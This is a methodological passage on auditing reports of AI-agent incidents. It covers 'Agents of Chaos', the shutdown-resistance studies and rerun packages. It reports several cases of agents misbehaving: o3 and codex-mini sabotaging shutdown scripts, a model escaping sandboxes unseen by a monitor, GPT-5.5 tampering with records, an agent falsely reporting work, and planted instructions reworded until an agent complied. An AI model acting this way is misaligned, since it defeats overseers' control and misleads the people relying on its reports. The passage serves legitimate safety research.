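Attribution errors matter most in a study about who can give an agent orders. The instructions that led to Ash's wipe came from a stranger, and the owner did not know about them. Yet when Shapira and colleagues discuss the wipe, they compare it to a classic AI problem in which a system follows its owner's instructions without understanding the side effects. They describe the events correctly later, when they discuss responsibility.

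They also describe one email in Jarvis's mailbox as containing a secret about Natalie Shapira. But the letter in the appendix is addressed to her and signed by Daniel, the agent's fictional owner, and the secrets in it are his. Its header names Shapira as the sender, so a checker who looked only at the header would wrongly confirm the claim.

The misplaced words in Mira's message are a copying error, which a program can catch by searching the log for every quotation under the name of the person or agent who supposedly wrote it. Here, the program would not find the sentence in Mira's messages but would find it in the conversation with Quinn.

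Dates can show that two passages are about different events. In Case 7, a researcher complains that Ash named people in a public post, which Shapira and colleagues trace to Case 1, where Ash published an account of wiping its mail. According to the log links, Ash received the complaint on 5 and 6 February, wiped the mail on 7 February, and posted about it the next day. If those dates are right, the complaint was about another post. The two cases also differ on whose idea the post was. Ash posted "autonomously" according to Case 7, but the owner had asked for a post according to Case 1.

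The home page has a similar problem with the order of events. Shapira and colleagues write that Shapira had already asked two agents to build a website when Chris Wendler proposed another plan, but in the emails they reproduce, the request is timed 12:24 and the plan 11:11. The emails may come from different time zones, in which case the times need labels.

### Omissions and summaries

Omissions are the hardest errors to find, because every sentence in the report can still be true. In Case 10, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" in a document that the researcher could edit, then added invented holidays with harmful instructions. Shapira and colleagues wrote in the February paper that Ash "readily complied". In the web edition, they explain that Ash refused roughly half the time, and that the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash complied.

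A checker who only looked for the events in the February paper would have missed the refusals. To find those, the checker has to read what happened before and after each event, or search for every occasion when someone gave the agent the same instruction. The correction also needs checking, because it gives a rate, "roughly half", without a denominator. The two versions also give different wording, both in quotation marks, for the researcher's reminder to Ash. The log would show whether the researcher sent one of them or both.

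Case 16 has a similar correction in the web edition. Doug warned Mira about a researcher's requests, and Mira said it would refuse them in future. Shapira and colleagues added that they found no lasting record of this policy in Mira's memory files, so they don't know whether Mira would have followed it. The home page still describes the two agents as negotiating a shared safety policy, without this qualification.

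Summaries can also contain events that are missing from the account they summarise. In the summary of Case 3, Jarvis refuses a direct request for a Social Security number, then reveals it when asked to forward the whole email. In the written account, the researcher asks for a list of emails, then for the text and a summary of each one. Jarvis refuses none of these requests, and nobody asks it to forward anything. Its only refusal comes earlier, while the researchers are filling the mailbox, when it declines to email details such as a Social Security number. The events in the summary may well have happened, but a checker should ask to see the messages, because the contrast between refusing and forwarding is the most striking part of the finding.

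The home page's description of Case 7 is even less accurate. Shapira and colleagues write there that the agent, Ash, gave in after "12+ principled refusals". In the full account, the only thing counted a dozen times is Ash saying it was done responding, after which it kept responding. At the start, Ash had already apologised and offered to remove the researcher's name.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

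After a check, the author knows how many errors the checker found but not how many are left. If two checkers work independently, the author can estimate the number left using the capture-recapture method that Theodoro applied to missing log entries.

Suppose the first checker finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors. The first checker found 80% of the second's errors, so 12 should be about 80% of the total:

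12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

One error therefore probably remains undetected. With such small numbers, the estimate is rough even if the method works perfectly. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of errors runs from 14 to 23, so anywhere from zero to nine could remain.

The calculation assumes that both checkers read the same version of the whole report, worked separately, and reported only real errors. It also assumes that all errors are about equally easy to find. The first three assumptions are fairly easy to satisfy, and the table shows what can happen when they fail.

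| Situation | First checker | Second checker | In common | Found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 12 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| The checkers shared their notes | 12 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Each concentrated on a different half | 12 | 10 | 4 | 18 | 30 |
| Two of the first checker's errors were not errors | 10 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12.5 |

Sharing notes makes the report look finished, while dividing the work suggests that 12 errors remain.

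The last assumption almost never holds. Both checkers are likely to notice a wrong number in the summary and to overlook a refusal that the author left out. Suppose the report has 15 errors that either checker could notice and 10 omissions that neither would. The checkers could still find 12 and 10 errors, with 8 in common, and the estimate would be 15 although the true total is 25. The result is best read as an estimate of how many errors this kind of checking can find.

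Fourteen errors are too few to estimate each kind separately, though doing so would help in a long report. Giving the second checker a different method is more useful. One person can check each statement in the report against the log, while the other starts from the log and looks for important events that the report leaves out. The two people will probably find more errors between them, but the formula no longer applies because each method tends to find different errors.

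### Using AI models as checkers

Comparing hundreds of statements with long logs is tedious, so it is natural to give the work to a model. In an email on 22 February, Wendler proposed that Claude Code do this for *Agents of Chaos* while it added the evidence links. Shapira and colleagues reproduce the email on the home page, but they don't report recall or a false-alarm rate in their account of the work.

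A model that does both jobs at once may misread a message, link it to a claim, and then treat the link as confirmation. Checking with a second model, or with the same model in a new session without the links, would be a better test. Even then, two models may miss the same things, so the capture-recapture formula is likely to underestimate the total.

Hit rates on related tasks range from 49% for Dai and colleagues' altered logs to 92% or more for Kirgis and colleagues' faulty benchmark tasks. Neither test measures how well a model checks a report against its logs.

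As with scanners for rare behaviour, most flags can be false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. Take a report with 300 checkable statements, of which 15 are wrong, and a model that flags 49% of wrong statements and 5% of correct ones, the rates from the altered logs:

| | Wrong statements | Correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 14 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 271 |
| Total | 15 | 285 |

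The author would have to look up only 21 statements instead of 300, but 14 of those 21 would be false alarms, and the model would have missed more than half of the errors. An author who accepted every suggestion would correct seven errors and introduce 14 new ones.

An author can measure a model's hit rate on their own report by planting errors in a copy. Someone else changes 20 statements, keeps a list of the changes and gives the copy to the model. If the model finds 14 of the 20, its hit rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. When it flags a statement that nobody changed, a person has to check the log before counting it as a false alarm, because the model may have found an error in the original report.

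The planted errors should resemble real ones. Changing "one hour" to "nine days" is easy, but a model that finds every changed number may still miss a wrong speaker or a missing approval. The person preparing the copy should also swap names, replace "edits" with "files", and delete a sentence about a refusal.

For each flag, the model should give the statement, the identifier of the log entry and the exact words in that entry that contradict the statement. A simple program can then discard any flag whose quotation is not in the entry. A person still has to decide whether the quoted words contradict the statement, and to read a random sample of the statements the model did not flag.

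## Inferring causes and motives from a record

A report can quote its logs correctly and still explain them wrongly. In a small example from *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers seemed to have trapped agents in a loop by accident, before they tried to do so deliberately. The agents kept answering each other until their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. The team learned only afterwards that a user had been stepping in every few messages and getting the agents to write more.

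The messages were real and the owner read them correctly, but wrongly inferred that each agent's message caused the next one. If it had, the exchange would have continued whenever people stayed silent. An exchange that depends on a user should stop soon after the user does. Checking the channel log could have settled this quickly, because it records who wrote between the agents' messages. Taking Flux offline ends the exchange under either explanation, so it could not show which was right.

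### An "unknown error" in the middle of a reply

Case Study 6 makes a more serious causal claim. It concerns Quinn, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained and hosted. Three of Quinn's replies broke off with the message "An unknown error occurred":

- A researcher asked about a colleague's work on getting DeepSeek's model to discuss subjects it normally avoids. Quinn's summary stopped at "When asked".
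- The researcher asked for help with the error, and Quinn began the summary again. In the middle of the English text came a stock sentence in Chinese, saying that it could not answer this question for now and suggesting a change of subject. Then the reply stopped.
- The researcher asked why a Hong Kong court had jailed the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai. Quinn listed the main facts in its written reasoning and stopped partway through explaining what they meant.

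Shapira and colleagues conclude that the provider's API (the service through which the harness reaches the model) cut off the replies because of their subject. They may well be right, but "unknown error" doesn't show why the replies stopped or which program stopped them, and at least five explanations are possible.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Run that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
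| A filter at the provider stops replies on sensitive subjects | All three subjects, and the stock sentence | None in the published excerpt | The same questions to the same model at another host |
| The model learned in training to refuse | The stock sentence | Quinn had already written much of each answer, and a refusal need not end in an error | The same run, in which the refusals should continue |
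| The reply contained a marker that models use to open their reasoning, and this confused the software | The second reply broke off at that marker | The first reply continued past one, and the third had none | A harmless question about how models mark their reasoning |
| OpenClaw or the connection failed | The vague error, and an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February, the date of the chat log | The stock sentence | The same questions sent straight to the provider, saving the raw response |
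| Long replies hit a time or length limit | Quinn was summarising web searches at length | The stock sentence | Harmless questions that need equally long answers |

The stock sentence is the best evidence in the case, because a broken connection doesn't produce a polite refusal in another language. The second reply therefore probably came from a filter or a trained refusal. The evidence that the other two did as well is mainly that they resemble the second. The distinction matters in practice because moving to another host would remove the provider's filter but not the model's training. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weights model that other companies can host, so researchers can test which of the two was the cause by running it elsewhere.

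The log may already contain a useful comparison. The researcher put the question about Lai to both Quinn and Ash, which ran on the same model. The published excerpt doesn't include an answer from Ash. If Ash answered in full, the filter explanation would need to account for that.

The case most lacks harmless questions of the same kind, such as one about a newspaper owner on trial in a country where the subject isn't sensitive for the provider. Suppose the researchers had asked three, and Quinn had answered them all. If the subject made no difference, the three failures would fall on the three sensitive questions one time in 20. If there had been six questions of each kind, and Quinn had failed all the sensitive ones and answered all the harmless ones, the chance would be one in 924.

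Shapira and colleagues also suggest that Kimi's refusals are linked to China's single-party political system. That explanation is plausible, but none of these runs could test it. Evidence of a company's reasons would have to come from its content rules, the laws that apply to it, or its staff.

### Missing controls and mentalistic language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems throughout research on AI scheming. They criticise it for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. The criticisms about missing controls and exaggerated language are the most relevant to inferring causes and motives.

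They give the example of a study of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and in the control condition told it to answer correctly. The model did worse in the first condition. This shows that a model can sandbag, but it doesn't rule out the much less worrying explanation that the model was just following instructions.

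A control can also test whether a frightening story is doing the work. Many shutdown experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, to finish a task and to let itself be turned off, and report that it sometimes picks the first. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with desserts. If a model told to recommend dessert A also learns that dessert B is better, and wavers in the same way, the experiment has measured how models handle contradictory instructions. (This control would not make a disabled off switch harmless, but it would change the explanation.)

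Summerfield and colleagues object to mentalistic words such as "knows" and "pretends" because they often imply more than an experiment measured. In one study, models read transcripts and judged, with better than chance accuracy, whether each came from a test. The researchers concluded that models often know when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort photographs of rooms from photographs of fields. They count behaviour as deception only if the agent misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts.

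The advice on language has met the most resistance, and there are good arguments against it. Strategic deception is hard even to define without mentioning beliefs, and papers that avoid words like "believe" can be very hard to read. Summerfield and colleagues use such words themselves when they praise a study for its control condition, in which "the model believed it would be retrained".

The deeper disagreement is about role play. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals nothing about the actor's wishes. A defender can reply that users deal with the character, usually a helpful assistant, and need to predict that character's aims. If so, an author can reasonably write about those aims, but has to show that they predict what the agent does outside the one scene where they appeared.

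Shapira and colleagues address this problem by stating that their mentalistic words are shorthand for observable behaviour. This works for "Ash refused", which a reader can replace with the message Ash sent, but not for their claim, in discussing the ethics of the mail wipe, that Ash's unwarranted confidence in its own objectivity contributed to its reckless conduct. There they use the mental state to explain the wipe, so replacing it with the observed behaviour would remove the explanation.

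### The case for reporting single incidents

Even so, authors need not wait for a controlled experiment. One incident can refute a claim that something never happens. It can also establish a capability if the behaviour is too elaborate to be an accident, such as a working twenty-step attack. Summerfield and colleagues accept that when models change every few months, running every possible control could delay a study until it is much less useful.

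A single detailed log can also rule out wrong explanations, even when it can't establish the right one. This is the strongest argument for publishing incidents with full logs. The user's messages were enough to reject the idea that the accidental loop sustained itself, without anyone running it again. In the Cincinnati incident, unrestricted access helps explain how the agent could install the software, but not why it did so that evening, because the agent had had the same access for about two weeks with no comparable installation on record.

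*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* sets a good example by including a box that sorts its conclusions by how well the case supports them. The case establishes that the agent escalated after receiving ordinary technical content, despite an earlier order to the contrary. It suggests, but does not establish, that the same kind of error occurs in other models. It does not establish how often this happens or whether the content caused the behaviour.

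The paper's wording is less careful. "Persuasion" and "trigger content" both imply that the content changed what the agent did, which the box leaves open. The agent already favoured the tool before it received the thread, so "continué" might have been enough on its own. Cuadros and Maiga propose an experiment that varies only the content. One version could send the agent the original thread, a dry description of the same tool, or an article on something else, each followed by "continué". A second set of runs could leave out the agent's earlier recommendation.

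### Did the models resist being shut down?

A 2025 dispute over shutdown experiments showed how much such variations can change the interpretation. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that its computer was about to shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

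They then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Some commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that shuts down can't finish its problems, so Schlatter and colleagues tried four clearer versions. These reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when the instruction included "even if you have not completed the task".

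The interpretability team at Google DeepMind built a similar test and began with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
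| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The precedence instruction also ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. The condition in the last row is the most informative because it removes the conflict without telling the model what matters most. If Gemini valued its own survival, it should have had as much reason to resist after finishing the problems as before.

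Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful sabotage, whereas Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem, the action that triggered the shutdown. A model that looked at the files and then complied would therefore be counted only in Google DeepMind's study. This helps explain why Gemini complied every time in the first study but only 84% of the time in the second, under broadly similar instructions.

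Along with the precedence instruction, Google DeepMind told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes done nothing, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining the procedure, in which case some of the earlier "resistance" was a failed attempt to obey.

Ambiguity doesn't explain all of Palisade's results. One of its prompts said that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction", which is hard to misunderstand, yet OpenAI's models often disabled the shutdown script even with prompts this clear. Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own test, where they worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording. It took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to phrasing.

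A commenter on the Palisade post changed Palisade's code to test another explanation, that these models behave as if a hidden grader were scoring the task, as one does in their training. The new prompt described the shutdown as part of what earns points. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided the shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. The commenter then added a line like one of Palisade's, telling the model that it would never run again. Palisade's line had substantially increased resistance in every model in its test, but here o3 and codex-mini never resisted, and o4-mini did so twice. The o3 result is the fairest test because the commenter had refined the prompt on the other two models.

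Palisade Research left the motive open in its July post. It later wrote in *Help keep AI under human control* that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt, which is close to Google DeepMind's explanation. Palisade adds that behavioural research mostly shows that a behaviour can occur, and reveals less than Palisade would like about when and why models act as they do.

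People still disagree about how worrying the explanation is. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly the reasoning people fear, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on. A participant defending the study replied that a goal that plain instructions can override is a much smaller problem than a drive that persists across tasks. Both positions are compatible with the results, which are good evidence that the tested models were trying to finish their task but weak evidence that they valued survival for its own sake.

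Later work has not settled how far this extends. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no sabotage for self-preservation when prompts no longer emphasised the goal. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz told Fortune that its prompts did not emphasise the goal, and in its experiments Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism.

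### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Google DeepMind used Gemini's written reasoning well. Whenever Gemini failed to comply with the shutdown despite the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning about finishing the task or saving its progress. The team treated this as a hypothesis about the cause and tested it by removing the conflict between the task and the shutdown. The resistance disappeared in those later runs, which is much better evidence of the cause than the reasoning alone.

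In the Palisade experiments, changing the prompt produced evidence against a motive that models had stated. Models often explained that they had ignored the user's shutdown instruction because the developer's instructions took priority. If that were the reason, they should have obeyed more often when Schlatter and colleagues moved the shutdown instruction into the developer's message, but they disabled the shutdown script more often.

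A model's reasoning can also leave out something that affected its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave a model a hint, saw it change its answer and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. (They report the result inconsistently. In one passage the reasoning mentions the hint in 20–30% of cases, and in another it omits the hint in 20–30%.) An author therefore can't conclude that something played no part because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

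This problem is getting worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI report from December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this can also make a fairly complicated decision without leaving any reasoning in the log.

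Recent models are also better at following instructions to leave a subject out of their reasoning, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models hide their reasons in ordinary use.

Relying on actions alone is also risky. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest of UK AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that was shown only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

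AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Answering those questions is easier than finding a motive. A monitor succeeds if it detects an agent deleting the wrong files, even if nobody learns why.

### Interviewing the agent afterwards

The main agent in Cincinnati gave three explanations of the same installation.

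| When | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Minute 12, when Cuadros objected | It had misread "continué" as permission |
| 18 hours later, in an unprompted message to the second agent | The installation had failed because a program was missing and it lacked administrator rights |
| In a later interview with Cuadros | The article had made its general duty to solve problems seem more important than the order to stand down |

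Cuadros and Maiga contrast the last two explanations and recommend structured interviews over unprompted reports. The interview did produce a better account of the rules the agent had broken, and the second explanation was also wrong about the outcome, since the 107 skills were in place. But the first and third explanations fit the log about equally well, and nothing in it shows which one describes what happened inside the model.

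The wording of the interview suggests that the agent was reconstructing its reasoning. It begins its explanation with "My flawed logic was likely", which is how someone might describe another person's thinking. It also labels its own thinking "motivated reasoning", a term from psychology. Cuadros and Maiga rightly warn that the interview is a story shaped by the questions and gives no special access to the model's computation.

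They still point out that the interview is consistent with their own explanation, a "directive weighting error". The agent had used almost the same phrase, "a critical weighting error". If they took the idea from the interview, or Cuadros suggested it in a question, the agreement isn't independent support. Their appendix prints the answers without the questions, so readers can't tell whether the agreement is independent.

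An author can test how much an interview adds by giving the same log and questions to a fresh copy of the model that took no part in the incident. If the copy gives much the same answers, the original agent's answers probably contain little that a reader of the log couldn't have written. The author can also ask leading questions in the opposite direction, such as "Which message gave you permission?" If the agent accepts every explanation it is offered, its answers are weak evidence for any of them.

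Interviews are most useful for finding claims to check. The agent said that just before the article arrived, it had concluded that the lab's systems were "brittle". In the published log excerpts, this conclusion first appears after the article arrived, in the reply that recommends the tool. A search of the earlier messages could show whether the agent identified the problem first or found a problem to fit the solution.

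### Matching the wording to the evidence

The verbs in a report show how much the author claims to know. The scale below uses the invoice agent from the start of this reference, with invented results for the additional runs. Each grade needs its own evidence as well as an accurate account of the event.

| Wording | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The log shows" | A record of the event in its context | The agent reported a comparison, but no tool call opened a file |
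| "After" | The times of both events, from the same clock | The agent reported the comparison after deleting the files |
| "Is consistent with" | An explanation that fits the record, and the main rivals that also fit | The report may hide a skipped step or merely repeat the wording of the instruction |
| "Probably because" | Details in the record that the rivals do not predict | The agent probably skipped the comparison to save time, since its reasoning mentions the time and it had a tool for opening files |
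| "Caused" | Repeated runs that differ only in the suspected cause | The agent skips the comparison in 14 of 20 runs with large folders and 1 of 20 with small ones |
| "In order to" | Runs in which the behaviour appears when it serves the goal and disappears when it does not, under several wordings | The agent stops skipping the comparison when it has a fast way to make it, in this task and in others |
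| "Intended to deceive" | Evidence that the agent could report the truth, and that it makes the false statement selectively, where the statement would mislead | Asked neutrally, the agent says that it compared nothing, but it claims a comparison when the user will accept the work only if there was one |

Some common words imply a grade without stating it. "Triggered" and "led to" are causal claims, and "tried to" attributes a goal to the agent. "Admitted" implies that the agent knew the truth all along, so "wrote" is safer when an agent corrects itself in a message. "Lied" belongs in the last row. The six-line transcript of the invoice run supports "falsely reported", which is enough reason for the firm not to rely on the agent's final messages.

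## Preparing a case so that others can rerun it

Showing what caused an agent's behaviour requires running the agent again, and the result is more convincing if someone other than the author does it. Other teams can do this only if the author saved both the agent's set-up as it was before the run and the log of the run itself.

### What a rerun package contains

A rerun package is everything another team needs to start the same agent in the same situation.

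| Item | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier, provider and dates, plus the weights if the licence allows | A name such as "Claude Opus" covers several models |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level and token limits | The run may stop before the behaviour appears |
| Harness | Version or commit, with any local changes | An upgrade may have removed the behaviour |
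| Instructions and memory | Prompts, configuration and memory files as they stood at the start | The new agent lacks what the old one had learned |
| Tools and permissions | Definition of each tool, and what the agent could reach with it | The new agent has different options |
| Environment | Image of the machine, with its files and software | A missing program sends the agent down another path |
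| Outside replies | What websites, mail servers and other services returned, with times | The agent reacts to different information |
| Human messages | Full text, sender, channel and time | An approval or a threat disappears from the story |
| Analysis | Scoring rule, grader prompt and code | Two teams count different things |

Token limits are easy to forget to report but can change a result considerably. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction. Claude gave the wrong label in 50.0% of calls with a limit of 10,000 tokens and in 74.4% with 32,000. The lower limit had cut off some answers before they reached the label.

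In OpenClaw, much of the package already exists as files. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, by Jan Gruber and Jan-Niclas Hilgert, maps their locations. One hidden folder contains nearly everything specific to the agent, including its settings, instructions, memory, scheduled jobs and session transcripts. An author who copies this folder before and after a run has most of the material needed to rerun it, but must remove the passwords and access keys before sharing the folder.

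The folder is incomplete because OpenClaw does not store the exact text it sends to the model at each step or explicitly log which tools were available. By default, it may also delete its records of delegated tasks an hour after creating them. Recording the traffic between the harness and the model, as Dai and colleagues did, would preserve the exact text sent to the model.

Memory files alone are not enough to rerun a case. In Case 7 of *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash deleted researchers' names from its memory files at one researcher's request, but the names were still in its current conversation. Someone who restored only the files would get an agent without the names.

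### Why the same set-up produces different runs

Gruber and Hilgert held constant everything they could control but still could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited the checklist it reads at each half-hourly wake-up. They attribute such differences to the model's random sampling, small changes in its input, and the replies of outside services. A team that looked only for a scheduled job would wrongly conclude that some reruns had failed.

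Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a rerun will give the same result, even though the model should then always choose the most likely next token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures on 500 coding tasks, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the gap did not disappear at temperature zero. Rounding differences in the hardware and the way a server processes requests together can still change which token comes out.

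A single different token can change whether an agent solves a task. In two reported runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the agent the author wanted to study. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. If an incident happened at the normal temperature, the reruns should use that temperature.

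Benchmark scores make agents look more repeatable than they are on any single task, because luck averages out over hundreds of tasks. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview's score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, but the agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. On the 37% that it solved in some attempts but not all, a reader with one transcript could see either a success or a failure.

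How much results vary between runs depends on the agent and the task. *BuildBench* (2025) reports a success rate of 53.0% ± 6.8 over three runs of an agent that compiles open-source software. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that stability varied with task difficulty and model ability. An author therefore has to measure the variation in their own set-up rather than borrow a figure from another study.

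Whether a rerun reproduces a case also depends on which part of the behaviour has to recur. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The inputs they gave those tools were less consistent, at 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly.

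Yagubyan calls the variation in details benign because it did not predict whether the agent completed the task. But a case study may be about those details. Two runs that each read a folder and send one email have identical tool sequences, even if one email goes to the owner and the other to a stranger. The author should therefore define what counts as a recurrence before starting the reruns.

The grader can vary as well. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separates the grader's variation from the agent's by repeating whole runs three times and, in another test, having a model grade the same transcripts three times. For Kimi 2.6, the standard deviation was 0.70 points across whole runs and 0.79 points when only the grading was repeated. For GPT-5.4, under two somewhat different settings, the figures were 1.21 and 0.95. Three repeats give only rough estimates, but the grader clearly accounted for a large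 part of the variation. Regrading the original transcripts is an easy check to make before attributing a different result to the agent.

Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 work on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, it removed the payment from the company's records. In another, it refused to send investors a misleading figure. In a third, it sent the figure and later warned the investors without telling the founder. GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs. A case study based on only one of these transcripts could have portrayed the model as complicit, cautious or willing to act against the founder, depending on the run.

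### What others can repeat from *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* is hard to rerun because nearly everything in the package changed during the study. The agents could rewrite the instructions that OpenClaw added to the model's context on every turn, and the researchers upgraded the harness partway through, on 10 February according to the web edition. Going by the dates of the linked logs, eleven of the sixteen cases happened before that day and two after it. Cases 6, 8 and 12 happened that day, so which version of the harness they used depends on the hour.

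Bau Lab's memory dashboard recovers part of the agents' history. It plots the 707 file edits by date, agent and size. To rebuild a file as it stood before a case, a researcher can take the last complete version and apply the later edits in order. If an edit replaces a phrase that is not in the rebuilt file, an earlier change is missing.

Ash made 2,489 tool calls on 1 February, the day before the study's timeline begins, so an agent started from a blank OpenClaw installation would lack everything Ash saved that day. The dashboard covers only Ash, Doug and Mira, so anyone rerunning the study would have to rebuild Flux, Jarvis and Quinn from other records.

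Ash's memory is especially hard to restore after the identity hijack in Case 8 because the dashboard's record of the recovery has a gap. Unless a later complete version of the memory exists, someone preparing Case 11, from 19 February, would have to start with an agent called Amber whose memory an attacker had written. It is also unclear whether Ash entered Case 10 before, during or after the attack. The logs for Case 10 are from 11 February. The dashboard gives the same date for the hijack, but the link in Case 8 gives 10 February. The times of the attack and of Ash's entry into Case 10 would resolve this.

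A case is also harder to rerun when a person adapted to the agent's replies. In Case 10, a researcher rewrote the planted instructions after each refusal, sometimes using what Ash had said. If Ash refuses for a different reason in a rerun, the old rewording may make no sense. Another team could send a fixed script or have a model play the researcher, as Lynch and colleagues do with Petri, a tool in which one model tests another. Both methods are useful, but they test a new interaction instead of repeating the old one.

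None of the sixteen cases can be rerun exactly. With the published material, the realistic options are roughly these:

| Cases | Reanalysis from the linked logs | New runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (first two attempts), 12 and 13 | Possible, though 12 and 13 link only to chat | Approximate rerun, since most of the researchers' messages still make sense on their own |
| 6 | Possible for the chat, but the linked session is Ash's, not Quinn's | Approximate rerun if the provider still runs the same model and filters |
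| 8 | Possible | Approximate rerun with a rebuilt memory |
| 5 | Partial, since a chat log can't confirm that the mail server failed | Replication with another mail server |
| 1, 2, 3, 7, 10, 14 and 15 | Possible, though 3, 14 and 15 link only to chat | Replication, because the researchers adapted to the agents' replies |
| 4 (last two attempts), 9, 11 and 16 | Possible, though 9 and 16 link only to chat | Replication, because other agents or a live network shaped the events |

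Anyone can keep a copy of Kimi K2.5, but rerunning the cases with Doug and Mira requires Anthropic to keep offering Claude Opus 4.6.

### Replay, restart and fresh run

There are three ways to run a case again, and they answer different questions.

| Method | What stays the same | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The conversation and the recorded tool results | Whether the model makes the same choice with the same information | The recording has no reply to a new tool call |
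| Restart | Files, memory and conversation saved partway through, with working tools | How often the behaviour follows from that situation | It does not show how often the situation arises |
| Fresh run | The original set-up and task | How often the whole event happens | A rare behaviour takes many runs |

Suppose the invoice firm replays its case. It gives the model the instruction and the recorded list of 212 files, then waits for the next tool call. If the model deletes the 19 files without opening any, the failure has recurred. If the model opens a file to compare the contents, the recording has no file contents to return, because the original agent never opened a file.

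If the firm's replay software returns an error at that point, the agent may give up on the comparison and delete the files after all, so the software would have caused the failure it was supposed to test. It is safer to stop the run there and record that the agent departed from the original. The departure may come early. In Yagubyan's experiment, 60% of the first differences between runs came in the first two steps.

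A restart avoids the problem because the tools work. The firm restores the folder and the conversation, and the agent can open whatever it chooses. A disk image may not be enough, since it does not restore running programs or changes on outside services. For example, restarting Ash just before it wiped its mail set-up would also require a mailbox in the right state.

The choice of restart point affects the result. Say the firm restarts the agent just after line 3, where its reasoning mentions that comparing the contents would take a while, and the agent goes on to make the false report in 40% of runs. If only one fresh run in eight reaches such a point, and the false report never happens any other way, the overall rate is:

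0.125 × 0.40 = 0.05

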